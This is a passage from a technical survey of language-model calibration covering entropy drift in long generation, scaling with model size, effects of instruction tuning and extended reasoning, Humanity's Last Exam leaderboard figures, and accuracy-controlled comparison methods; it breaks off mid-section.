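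$$H=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat p}\bigl[-\log\hat p(y\mid x)\bigr],\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\bigl[-\log\hat p(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

$H$ and $L$ both use the model's probabilities, but $H$ averages over text the model wrote and $L$ over text people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if $H=L$. The calibration error is $|H-L|$, usually divided by the number of tokens.

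Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive or copied. When Qwen2.5-14B continued Wikipedia articles, one excerpt with an entropy of 0.07 nats per token fluently described an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues class this kind of text as repetitive or memorised. Excerpts near 2.5 nats read like ordinary prose, and one at 7.6 nats was a string of broken markup.

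This measure can be computed without correct answers or bins, both of which ECE requires. Cao and colleagues derive it from ordinary calibration by replacing "right or wrong" with log loss, then requiring a match only on average rather than at every level of confidence. It therefore resembles ECE computed with a single bin, and too much entropy on some prompts can cancel too little on others. A model with zero calibration error by this measure may still write falsehoods.

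### How errors accumulate

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested four models of that period. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss or entropy in nats, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next token. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 by the 700th word of its own text, a gap of about 0.95 nats. Perplexity also rose as the other three models generated text.

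The usual explanation is that a model occasionally samples an improbable token, which puts it in a context unlike those it trained on. Its next prediction is then less certain, which makes another improbable token more likely.

A model can have low log loss and still degrade when it generates long text. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that predicts perfectly except that, at each step of a text of $T$ tokens, it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random words. With $T=1{,}000$, this fault adds at most about 0.001 nats per token to the log loss on human text, but about 63% of the texts the model generates have switched to random words by the last token.

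*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of feedback in accuracy. Models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, and the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn after an error-free record, so length alone had little effect on them, but they too got worse as errors were added. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers in the context could mislead models even on problems where they had initially been very confident.

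### A model that derails on rare tokens

Cao and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to study how fast error accumulation should shrink with more training data. The model trains on $m$ tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary in which the $i$th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With a larger $\alpha$, rare tokens make up less of the text.

The model then writes by sampling from the tokens it has seen. As long as every token in its context appeared at least twice in training, it carries on normally. Once it writes a token it saw only once, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant $C$. If the chance of derailing at each step is $q$, and $qt$ is small, the entropy at step $t$ is approximately

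$$H_t\approx H_0+q\,t\,C.$$

The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text so far. The average error per token therefore doubles when the text becomes twice as long.

The chance $q$ is the share of the training data made up of tokens seen exactly once. A rough argument shows how it depends on $m$. Tokens seen about once have a probability near $1/m$, which puts them at a rank near $m^{1/\alpha}$. The number of such tokens grows at the same rate, and each makes up $1/m$ of the data, so

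$$q\propto\frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m}=m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

More data makes any given token less likely to be rare, but it also brings in new rare tokens. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the two effects almost cancel.

Cutting $q$ to a tenth takes $10^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ times as much data. For a collection of stories with $\alpha=1.114$, the exponent $1/\alpha-1$ is about −0.10, so a tenfold reduction takes roughly $10^{10}$ times as much data. For computer code with $\alpha=1.5$, the exponent is −0.33, and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as much. Doubling the length of the text without increasing the average error per token requires halving $q$, which takes about 870 times as much data for the stories and 8 times as much for the code.

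A modern language model has seen almost every token in its vocabulary many times, so the theoretical model does not literally describe it. Cao and colleagues suppose that ideas and other patterns in text follow a similar law, so that a language model always sees some of them only once. However, they measured $\alpha$ from the frequencies of the 5,000 most common words or symbols, and the frequencies of ideas might fall off at a different rate.

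### Nineteen base models on prose and code

To test the prediction, Cao and colleagues measured 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from WritingPrompts and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. Each test used 5,000 examples. The model read any story prompt or programming problem, then 128 tokens of the human text, and generated up to 1,024 tokens at a temperature of 1.

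For each model family and dataset, a fitted power law relates calibration error to the number of parameters. An exponent of 0 means that error does not change with size, and a more negative exponent means that error falls faster as models grow.

| Dataset | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
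| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In nearly all cases, entropy was well above log loss, and the gap widened as the text went on. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose more slowly in larger models.

Cao and colleagues conclude that miscalibration on prose improves very slowly with scale. This fits the older model families, but the newer ones improved somewhat faster than "very slowly" suggests. Going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters cuts the error by nearly half with an exponent of −0.13, and by more than 80% with an exponent of −0.35. Still, at −0.13 a tenfold reduction would take about 50 million times as many parameters, so increasing model size alone is not a practical way to fix miscalibration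 on prose.

The agreement with the simple model is suggestive at best. The three datasets give only three points relating $\alpha$ to the exponent, and the derivation does not cover the first because it requires $\alpha$ above 1. The prediction is also about the amount of training data, but the experiment varied the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that data grows in proportion to model size, but every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. The simple model would therefore predict no improvement with size for Pythia on any dataset.

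It is also unclear why the newer families improve faster. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training data are responsible, especially a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text. Only Pythia's developers have published enough detail to check this.

### Lower entropy at the cost of variety

Chat models nevertheless write long, coherent answers, partly because developers rarely sample from the full distribution of a base model. They lower the temperature or leave out unlikely tokens, and they train the model to follow instructions. Each of these changes reduces entropy, but Cao and colleagues found that each also tends to raise the log loss on human text.

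The three-token example shows why. If the probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 match human usage, entropy and log loss are both 0.80 nats. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Entropy then falls to 0.35, but log loss rises to 0.99 because people still use the second and third tokens as often as before. Cao and colleagues treat higher log loss as a loss of diversity, since the model gives too little probability to some of what people write.

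Among the temperatures tested, from 1 down to 0.8, the one at which entropy matched log loss was similar for models of different sizes. This is what we would expect if size barely affects calibration error on prose. The similarity may also explain why people apply similar amounts of truncation to large and small models.

Instruction tuning had a similar effect in Qwen2.5, where the largest models ended up with too little entropy rather than too much. The effect was also stronger in larger models, but this pattern did not hold across families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning appeared to increase the calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect that a problem in how their software split the text into tokens caused this.

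Leaving out unlikely tokens may even reverse the upward drift. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Entropy per token usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and instruction-tuned models. This is consistent with the results of Cao and colleagues, because the discarded 10% contains the rare tokens that they think cause derailment. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, entropy jumped but fell again as the model continued writing, which casts doubt on the assumption that derailment is permanent.

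### Calibrating without raising log loss

The trade-off is avoidable in theory. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts, rather than to each token separately, can make entropy equal log loss without raising the log loss. Computing the new probabilities exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text. This helps explain why base models can be well calibrated on short answers, including when confidence is measured as the share of samples that express the same answer, and still drift in long text. Pretraining has probably made the corrections that are easy to learn, but not this harder one.

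Cao and colleagues replace the sum with a prediction. For each candidate token, they ask how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose that token. With $F_t(y_t)$ for this future entropy and $w_t$ for a fitted weight, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\exp\bigl\{(1+w_t)\log\hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-w_t\,F_t(y_t)\bigr\}.$$

When $w_t$ is positive, tokens that lead to disordered text become less likely, while a rare token that leads to ordinary text loses less probability. A lower temperature penalises both alike. The procedure chooses each weight to minimise log loss, starting at the last token and working backwards.

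Under the theorem, the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's. If the predictions of future entropy are off by at most $\delta$ on average and the weights are exact, the calibration error is at most $2\delta$ per token. The proof assumes that some efficient algorithm can learn to make these predictions from a reasonable number of examples, and that they remain accurate on new text.

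Cao and colleagues think this assumption is plausible because neural networks fit many functions well, but it is demanding. With 1,000 tokens left at 2.5 nats each, the future entropy is about 2,500 nats, and the theorem is useful only if the error is well below 1 nat. The task may be easier in practice because only differences between candidate tokens affect the adjusted probabilities. The procedure, which Cao and colleagues call impractical, also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, or about 100 million for a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. In 2019, Braverman and colleagues used a cruder version that looks only one token ahead to lower the perplexity of a small recurrent network's long texts by almost 20 points.

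### Claims within long answers

In the earlier LITCAB study (2023), Liu and colleagues tested whether larger models are better calibrated about the truth of the long text they write. They had models write biographies and encyclopedia-style paragraphs. GPT-3.5 split each paragraph into separate claims and found the passage that expressed each one. The researchers used the length-normalised probability of that passage as the model's confidence in the claim, and GPT-4 checked the claim against Wikipedia. A third paragraph-level task used questions with many answers, and the researchers checked the models' answers against a reference list.

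Averaging their results over the tasks at each length gives the following ECE, in percentage points, for the original LLaMA models.

| Response | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase (3 tasks) | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Sentence (2 tasks) | 11.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Paragraph (3 tasks) | 16.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 |

Calibration improved with size on short answers but not on longer ones, where the differences are small and their direction varies by task. From 7 billion to 30 billion parameters, ECE fell from 14.3 to 10.5 points on biographies but rose from 10.2 to 16.5 on encyclopedia-style paragraphs, a test with only 100 subjects. Liu and colleagues compressed the 30-billion-parameter model but not the smaller ones, which may have affected its probabilities. In Llama 2, average ECE fell slightly from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters at all three lengths.

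Later work has moved away from using token probabilities to measure confidence in a claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to state a separate confidence for each claim as it reasons. Müller and colleagues generated repeated long responses to science and mathematics questions and compared the final answers. The average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets. Agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, but confidence computed from the token probabilities of the whole response was not. They tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models this way, so the result does not show that base models stay calibrated over responses of that length.

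## Model size and calibration after instruction and reasoning training

Most people use post-trained models, and few of them see token probabilities. They judge a model's confidence from the wording of its answers, or from a percentage if they ask for one. Larger post-trained models usually have lower calibration error on these measures, mostly because accuracy rises with size while stated confidence barely changes.

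### Eighty models on one exam

Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They prompted each model to give a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of its answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to use hedging words wherever it was unsure.

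Tao and colleagues measured three kinds of confidence from each response: the stated number, the length-normalised probability of the whole response, and a rating by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick of how confident the wording sounded with the number removed. They computed ECE with ten bins, and adaptive bins gave similar results. Since all three confidences belong to the same answers, differences between them cannot come from differences in accuracy.

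Comparisons between models are less reliable because Tao and colleagues dropped every response without a readable answer or confidence. This removed 17% of responses on average and up to 5,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Their results for GPT-4.1-mini were stable across random halves of the test, but the questions on which a small model fails to follow the answer format are not a random sample.

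The dense Qwen3 models, with extended reasoning mode switched off, show most clearly how calibration varies with size. The last column of the table is from an additional test in which each model answered every question ten more times. In that test, confidence is the share of new answers that agree with the original one.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability | ECE, hedging | ECE, agreement |
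|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| 1.7B | 39.9 | 49.9 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 29.9 |
| 4B | 52.9 | 37.0 | 41.8 | 32.8 | 25.8 |
| 8B | 58.7 | 32.0 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 22.6 |
| 14B | 63.2 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 17.8 |
| 32B | 69.7 | 22.8 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 8.2 |

All four errors fall with each increase in model size. Tao and colleagues add that the gains level off among the larger models. This holds for stated confidence, whose ECE fell by 29 percentage points between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and by 14 between 4 billion and 32 billion, but not for token probabilities, whose ECE roughly halved in the last increase alone.

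Qwen3 models probably stated about 90% confidence on average at every size, whether they answered a quarter of the questions correctly or 70% of them. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 45 points and the ECE of stated confidence fell by 44, and the sum of the two stayed between 90 and 93. This sum is the highest that average confidence could have been, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, the sum equals its average confidence.

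By contrast, the same total for agreement among samples was 58 for the smallest model and about 80 for the three largest, so a weak model gives inconsistent answers more often even while it states high confidence. The AUROC of agreement also rose with size, from 0.63 to 0.82. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.71 at 8 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 32 billion.

Hedging had the best average ECE and AUROC of the three single-response measures across all 80 models. Part of that advantage is probably spurious for small models, which often ignored the instructions. Llama 4 Maverick tended to give such responses low confidence, and many of them were also wrong, so the measure's AUROC was higher for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.76) than for the largest (0.71). Tao and colleagues note this effect on AUROC, but giving wrong responses low confidence would also lower a small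 model's ECE.

Stated-confidence ECE continues to fall in larger models from other families. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 36.1 points at 8 billion parameters to 28.2 at 70 billion and 16.5 at 405 billion. Accuracy rose from 45% to 72% over the same range.

### Equal accuracy, unequal calibration

Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Six models in the same comparison answered 77% to 79% of the questions correctly, but the highest ECE for stated confidence among them was more than twice the lowest.

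| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 beta | 77.4 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek chat | 78.4 | 11.2 | not available |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2 | 11.9 | not available |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7 | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5 | 17.7 | 9.1 |

Tao and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 as accurate but poorly calibrated. This is true of its stated confidence and its hedging, but its token probabilities were much better calibrated than Grok 3's.

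### Small models with a fixed confidence

Qwen3's near-constant confidence is inferred from two averages. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measured near-constant confidence directly in eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer letter and a whole-number confidence for questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA.

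In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%. Without the shuffling, a weak model that favored the first option could have looked both accurate and well calibrated.

Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models state lower confidence. The Qwen2.5 results fit this pattern, with one exception.

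| Parameters | ARC accuracy (%) | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7 | 49.7 | 22.4 | 63.1 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 21.0 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| 3B | 75.0 | 22.9 | 59.0 | 38.9 |
| 7B | 87.9 | 4.3 | 69.2 | 21.1 |
| 14B | 91.8 | 2.3 | 78.5 | 12.9 |

On ARC, the 3-billion-parameter model was 8.5 points more accurate than the next smaller one, but its ECE was 1.9 points higher. Its average confidence must have been higher too, so confidence is only approximately fixed across model sizes.

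The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 4.3 points on ARC. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 19 points lower and its ECE 17 points higher, as expected if its confidence barely changed. Even in the largest models, confidence was weak at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance.

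The smallest models also resist the simplest correction. Temperature scaling, in this setting, divides the log-odds of a stated confidence by a positive number $T$. If a model always states more than 50%, the log-odds are positive, and dividing them by $T$ leaves them positive. The corrected confidence therefore stays above 50%, and if accuracy is below one half,

$$\mathrm{ECE}>\tfrac12-\text{accuracy}.$$

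The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 27.6 points. The lowest ECE Shen achieved was 28.3 points. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ran into this limit, all with models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

Platt scaling removes the limit by adding a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. It reduced ECE on ARC to 2.2 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model then has no advantage in ECE, although it answers 92% of the questions correctly and the smaller model only a third. Neither rescaling alone nor Platt scaling changes the order of the answers by confidence, so neither improves discrimination.

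Model size still strongly affects whether a model's answers are reliable enough to act on. Shen used 200 labelled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% statistical assurance, no more than 20% of a model's answers would be wrong. Only three combinations of model and benchmark had such a threshold: the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on ARC, where nearly all questions were above it, and the 14-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, where 43.6% were. No combination met a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few to support so strict a guarantee.

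### Whether post-training helps or harms

According to Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found higher ECE after instruction tuning. Tao and colleagues, however, reported that post-training improved calibration for all three kinds of confidence across Qwen3 model sizes. The findings could differ because of the kind of confidence, the training method or the task.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of confidence measured, as Tao and colleagues' detailed results show. Each cell below gives the figure for the base model, then the figure for the post-trained model with extended reasoning switched off. The last row is a sparse model.

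| Qwen3 model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability | ECE, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5 → 24.8 | 71.1 → 66.3 | 54.6 → 57.9 | 32.1 → 35.6 |
| 1.7B | 37.4 → 39.9 | 53.9 → 49.9 | 43.5 → 53.9 | 33.4 → 33.7 |
| 4B | 52.6 → 52.9 | 40.3 → 37.0 | 32.4 → 41.8 | 32.9 → 32.8 |
| 8B | 55.6 → 58.7 | 35.9 → 32.0 | 31.0 → 36.3 | 30.7 → 29.9 |
| 14B | 59.3 → 63.2 | 33.5 → 26.6 | 27.0 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 24.7 |
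| 30B-A3B | 60.4 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 26.4 | 25.3 → 26.9 | 26.9 → 24.3 |

Post-training lowered the ECE of stated confidence and raised the ECE of token probabilities in all six models. The 4-billion-parameter model gives the clearest comparison because its accuracy hardly changed. Its ECE fell by 3.3 points for stated confidence and rose by 9.4 points for token probabilities. Post-training also worsened the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities, so the two sources agree on the measure they share.

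Token probabilities in Qwen3 were too high, but they became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC rose in five of the six models, including from 0.56 to 0.73 in the sparse one.

Müller and colleagues measured calibration from the probability that models assigned to a single answer letter. They gave base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers more than 25,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, school mathematics, ARC-Challenge and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern the researchers call polarisation.

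Polarisation is harder to correct than ordinary overconfidence because the model's confidences are nearly identical, which leaves little variation for a recalibration method to use. Since these confidences are close to 1, ECE is roughly the model's error rate. A larger polarised model would therefore have a lower ECE simply because it makes fewer mistakes, as is also the case with stated confidence.

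This collapse may differ from Qwen3's improved AUROC because the two studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an explanation, many of which remain uncertain even when the answer is not, whereas Müller and colleagues used only the final letter.

The training method seems to affect how much calibration worsens. Mistral's instruction-tuned models showed little polarisation, and Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral-7B versions suggested that preference training harms calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. Neither result isolates the cause. Developers rarely publish their full training procedures, and Müller and colleagues compared finished models without training any themselves.

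The task appears to affect the size of the error more than its direction. ECE was much higher on school mathematics and GPQA than on MMLU, but polarisation appeared on all four sets of questions. The prompt may also matter, because under the chosen prompt base models put on average only 24% of their probability on the four answer letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to 1, so a base model's measured confidence describes a choice among letters that it would seldom have made on its own.

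In the experiment on long responses, the instruction-tuned models repeatedly gave the same few high confidence figures, which had no visible relation to accuracy. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether the answer was right or not. The experiment included no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training improves stated confidence.

Agreement among the final answers stayed well calibrated in that experiment, but the multiple-choice test was easier than it sounds because the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would have been right 75% of the time. When Tao and colleagues had models choose among all the options, they found an ECE for agreement of 22.6 points at 8 billion parameters. The arithmetic questions are better evidence that agreement can stay calibrated after post-training, because the models had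 to produce a number.

### Extended reasoning

Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a thinking mode, in which they first write out a long chain of reasoning. Tao and colleagues found that thinking mode lowered ECE at every size. The table gives each model's ECE without thinking, then with it.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8 → 41.5 | 66.3 → 55.6 | 57.9 → 37.5 |
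| 1.7B | 39.9 → 69.5 | 49.9 → 24.9 | 53.9 → 22.4 |
| 4B | 52.9 → 76.6 | 37.0 → 16.5 | 41.8 → 14.2 |
| 8B | 58.7 → 84.0 | 32.0 → 7.3 | 36.3 → 7.2 |
| 14B | 63.2 → 82.9 | 26.6 → 9.6 | 29.2 → 9.0 |
| 32B | 69.7 → 84.1 | 22.8 → 9.9 | 14.9 → 4.2 |
| 235B-A22B | 72.8 → 88.0 | 19.3 → 2.5 | 19.0 → 4.8 |

They describe this as an improvement that does not need higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by at least 14 points in every row. With thinking on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter model with thinking off, but its stated confidence was slightly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 24.9 points against 22.8. In that comparison, at least, thinking did not improve calibration beyond the effect of more correct answers.

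Part of their case is that the largest Qwen3 model was exceptionally well calibrated despite an accuracy of only 67%, but their detailed results list its accuracy as 88%. The lower figure may count unreadable responses as wrong, while the higher one excludes them. Reasoning models were especially likely to reach the token limit before answering, probably on hard questions. If so, excluding those responses raised the accuracy of thinking mode and made its calibration look better than it was.

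Model size mattered less in thinking mode. Between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed near 84% and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 7.3 to 9.9 points. ECE then fell in the largest model, which is sparse, as accuracy rose to 88%. Roughly constant confidence would again produce this drop.

Thinking did improve discrimination. In the dense models with at least 4 billion parameters, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 with thinking and 0.57 to 0.70 without it. Some of that gain may also be due to the dropped responses, but higher accuracy alone would not produce it.

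Other developers' reasoning models do not all behave this way. In Müller and colleagues' letter test, Qwen3 and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 still spread their probability over several options after reasoning, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities were pushed towards 0 or 1.

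The models divided more by developer than by size or architecture. Both gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, were on the polarised side. Müller and colleagues suspect that the reasoning training itself is responsible, but they could not test this. The Magistral result is less certain than the others. The model often failed to finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to choose a letter, which may have affected the probabilities.

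The results here also depend on whether confidence is measured from letter probabilities or from the confidence a model states. The gpt-oss models had very uninformative letter probabilities, but they gave the most useful stated confidence on the hardest science questions.

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

The most regularly published calibration figures for the most capable commercial models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in a paper of the same name and reported that leading models were inaccurate and poorly calibrated on it. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. This error is the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so it is not comparable with the ECE figures above.

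The organisers' choice of questions also inflates the calibration error. According to Scale Labs, human reviewers considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. This selection makes those models look overconfident, even if they are calibrated on ordinary questions. Later models were not used to select the questions, so their error would tend to be lower even if they were no better calibrated on ordinary questions.

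For the named results below, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the April 2025 figures. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the leaderboard as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier copy gives it as of 18 February 2026. The last column shows the approximate error for a model with the same accuracy that always states 100% confidence.

| Model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (RMS) | Error at constant 100% |
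|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| o4-mini (high) | April 2025 | 18.1 | 57 | 82 |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a much lower error than o1, almost entirely because it was more accurate. Its error was 51, close to the 54 it would have had if it had claimed certainty on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but its error was 13 points lower, so its stated confidence must have differed in a useful way, or at least been lower on average.

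Lower confidence alone can greatly reduce calibration error, as OpenAI's o3 shows. Its average confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 but kept its answers. With random confidence, o3's error was 36, not significantly different from the 34 it had with its stated confidence. For o1, random confidence reduced the error from 83 to 45.

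They then tested the same models on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and each answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. o3 was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 84% and its calibration error was 24, while the other three models had errors of 3 or 4. When Han and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's average confidence rose to 90% and its error fell to 9, although its responses still did not include the explanation.

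The models' confidence falls on harder questions, but by far less than their accuracy does. The accuracy of o1 was 88 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam than on GSM8K, but its average confidence was only 7 points lower.

Differences of two or three points on the leaderboard mean little, because the published errors may be off by that much. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy should never be smaller than the difference between their averages. But o1 has a published error of 83 points and a difference of 85, and o3-mini has a published error of about 80 and a difference of about 83. Either the calculation leaves out some answers or it slightly understates the error.

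Mistakes in the answer key are a larger concern as models improve. The February 2026 copy of *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with high confidence is counted as overconfident. The benchmark's makers now maintain a continually revised version and have released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 80.2% on that set and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, but those results don't include calibration error.

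On the leaderboard whose latest notice is dated 17 September 2026, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% on the original set and a calibration error of 39. The next model has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. Random confidence at that accuracy would give an error of roughly 25 to 30, so this model appears to do better relative to random confidence than o3 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has nearly the same accuracy as this second model but an error of 51.

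Calibration error varies similarly lower on the leaderboard, where models with about 20% accuracy have errors from 34 to 72. The leaderboard data are not enough to determine how much of this variation is due to size, since most developers of these models do not disclose parameter counts.

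## How differences in accuracy distort calibration comparisons

Small post-trained models of different sizes state nearly the same confidence, so most of the difference in their ECE comes from accuracy. The arithmetic is simplest for a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is $|a-q|$. If the model is overconfident, $a$ is below $q$, and

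$$\mathrm{ECE}=q-a.$$

If two models assign a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, the one with an accuracy of 0.6 has an ECE of 0.3 and the one with an accuracy of 0.8 has an ECE of 0.1. The more accurate model has a third of the error, although their confidence is identical.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. If both models have a constant confidence of 0.9, the less accurate model has a Brier score of 0.33 and the more accurate one has a score of 0.17.

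Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the argument to models whose confidence varies. Let $c_R$ be a model's average confidence when it is right and $c_W$ its average when it is wrong. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which works out as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=(1-a)\,c_W-a\,(1-c_R).$$

The first term is the model's confidence on wrong answers, and the second is how far its confidence falls short of 1 on right answers. Suppose two such models have the same $c_R$ and $c_W$, but one is 20 points more accurate. If $c_R$ and $c_W$ are both 0.9, the more accurate model's ECE is 20 points lower. If $c_R$ is 0.9 and $c_W$ is 0.5, it is 12 points lower. Differences in accuracy therefore distort the comparison most when models are almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

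The effect reverses for underconfident models. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on school mathematics, and its calibration error would probably have been lower if it had made a few more mistakes at the same confidence.

### Three ways to equalise accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways.

The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The two models then have the same accuracy on the same questions, so any difference in ECE must come from their confidence. The drawback is that this view discards data. Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset that Yang and colleagues tested, it kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

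The distribution-aligned view keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If the stronger model has accuracy $a_s$ and the weaker one $a_w$, each of the stronger model's answers receives the weight

$$w=\begin{cases}a_w/a_s & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2pt](1-a_w)/(1-a_s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

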